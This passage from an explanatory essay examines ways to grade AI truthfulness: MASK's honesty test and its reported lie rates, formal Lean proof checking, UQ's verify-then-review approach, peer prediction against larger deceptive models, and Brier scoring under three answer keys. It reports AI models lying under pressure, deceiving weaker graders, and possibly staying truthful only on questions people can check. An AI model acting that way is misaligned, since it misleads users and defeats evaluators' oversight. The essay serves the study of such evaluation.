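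A prediction market needs an event that settles the bets. "Will an independent laboratory find by June that this coating corrodes copper?" is a good question for one. The origin of COVID-19 may never be settled, so traders would have to bet on what some future panel will conclude. The evaluation would then still defer to a top-ranked source, which would be that panel.

### Questions that don't require a trusted source

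Tests of honesty such as MASK don't need an answer key because they compare a model's statements with its own beliefs. Ren and colleagues found in early 2025 that leading models often lied, at rates from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models are long out of date, but the checks on the method are still relevant. The automated verdicts matched manual labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the test's verdict 83.6% of the time.

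MASK has several gaps:

- It counts evasion separately from lying, so a model that dodged every awkward question would get a perfect honesty score.
- It covers only false statements, so a model can mislead by leaving things out.
- It records a sincere mistake if a model repeats the same falsehood in every setting.

MASK leaves out contested claims, but honesty tests could cover them. Evaluators could ask a model neutrally how likely it is that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, then ask it to brief a politician who wants a particular answer. If its estimate rose from 25% to 90% without new evidence, the model would fail, and evaluators wouldn't need to know the virus's origin to judge this. The test wouldn't show whether 25% was a sensible estimate.

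To test truthfulness itself, evaluators can choose claims they can check directly. Formal proofs are the clearest case. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

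A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after people had checked four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted it beforehand, as part of Lean's main mathematical library.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
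4. Every step is valid. Several independently written checking programs accepted the proof.

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat most of this. Rubinstein (2026) published the scripts for a separate set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and all of the checks finished without errors. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof was still unfinished on 22 November, so mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they had a complete explanation they could read.

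The first check still depends on human judgment. A computer can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to decide whether it expresses the question they meant to ask. This decision is manageable in number theory, where experts agree on the definitions. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of "masks work", so a test built only on formal proofs would leave out most of what people ask chatbots.

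### When the system knows more than its evaluators

The proof also shows why a ranking of sources can't certify a new discovery. As with 3-SAT, a key based on textbooks and journals would have been out of date as soon as the proof appeared. Reordering the sources wouldn't have helped, because a ranking, like weighted votes and truth discovery, can only choose among answers that its sources have already published. Adding the Lean community to the list would have fixed this case but wouldn't help with a discovery in chemistry.

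Evans and colleagues describe a general dilemma for evaluators who can't verify a system's claim. If they penalise the claim, users may lose the benefit of the system's accurate information, but if they assume it is correct, the system can lie freely.

The Track Record Argument implies that evaluators should defer to a system once it is right more often than they are. They would then be letting the system grade its own answers, so every answer would get full marks.

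A probability key offers little protection by itself. If the key assigns a claim a probability of 5% and a model that has found a proof assigns it 99%, the expected penalty is 0.93, almost as high as under a strict ranking. The key helps only if evaluators can revise it quickly when the model presents its evidence, which requires some form of appeal.

An appeal can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to test models on 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Because there is no answer key, language models first try to rule out wrong answers, and people then examine the rest. The best model of the time passed the first stage on 15% of the questions, and human reviewers had already confirmed some of those answers as correct.

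In a separate trial on questions with known answers, Nie and colleagues found that models' ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them. They warn that their automated checkers are often wrong, so passing the first stage proves little until a person has checked the answer.

Some claims will be too hard for evaluators even to check. For these, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how well it helps a third party predict other models' answers. A small model called the expert first estimates how likely model B is to give the answer it gave. Then the expert sees model A's answer and estimates again. Model A's score is

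ln(probability after seeing A's answer) − ln(probability before)

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, A scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate to 10% instead, A scores about −0.7. The idea is that a person who has solved a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so an informed, honest answer predicts other answers better than a made-up one.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no model can expect to gain by answering dishonestly if the others are honest. The models must either all start from the same prior beliefs or form a large and diverse pool. In experiments, models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger, and it resisted deception better as the size gap grew.

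Peer prediction rewards models for reporting what they believe, which may be false. If ten models have learned the same misconception from the same encyclopedia, each one's answer will help predict the others', and all ten can score well. Like truth discovery, the method has trouble with sources that make the same mistakes.

Evans and colleagues make two further suggestions. Evaluators could use AI systems they already trust to judge the ones they don't, although they would first need a way to establish that trust. They could also ask a system follow-up questions whose answers are easier to check, such as whether a user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. Evaluators could then pay someone to research a random sample of topics and see whether the system was right.

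Developers may hope that a system trained to be truthful on checkable questions will also be truthful on the rest. Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether this would happen. Success on the checkable questions is some evidence that it would, but a system that can tell which answers people can check could be truthful only on those.

### One question under three keys

The pipe-coating question shows how the choice of key affects a score. As before, the agency (right 90% of the time) has published that the coating corrodes copper, and five journals (each right 70% of the time) have published that it doesn't, which leaves a 12% chance that it does. Graders have found no sign that the journals copied one another, and the agency didn't consider their tests. The three entries might read as follows:

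| | Strict ranking | Overridable default | Probability key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it corrode copper?** | Yes | No (provisional) | 12% likely |
| **Reason** | The agency ranks first | Five tests that the agency didn't consider contradict it | Weighted vote of all six sources |
| **Next review** | When the agency changes its answer | In one year, or on appeal | In one year, or on appeal |

Three models answer the question. The first repeats the agency's position with full confidence, the second contradicts it with full confidence, and the third says that the coating probably doesn't corrode copper and puts the chance that it does at 20%. These are their Brier penalties, where lower is better:

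| Answer | Strict ranking | Overridable default | Probability key (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (100%) | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "No" (0%) | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| "Probably not" (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The strict ranking gives a perfect score to the answer that is most likely false. The overridable default gives the highest score to the confident "no", which is probably right but stated with more certainty than the evidence supports. Only the probability key scores the hedged answer highest, and the margin is less than 0.01, so an evaluation would need many such questions to tell a well-calibrated model from a slightly overconfident one.

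Now suppose graders discover that all five journals reprinted one laboratory's report. The chance that the coating corrodes copper rises to 79%, so the strict ranking had the more likely answer all along. Graders change the probability key to 79% and return the overridable default to "yes", since a single report isn't enough to overrule the agency. If another laboratory then tests the coating thoroughly and finds no corrosion, graders can correct both entries the same day, while the strict entry stays at "yes" until the agency changes its position.
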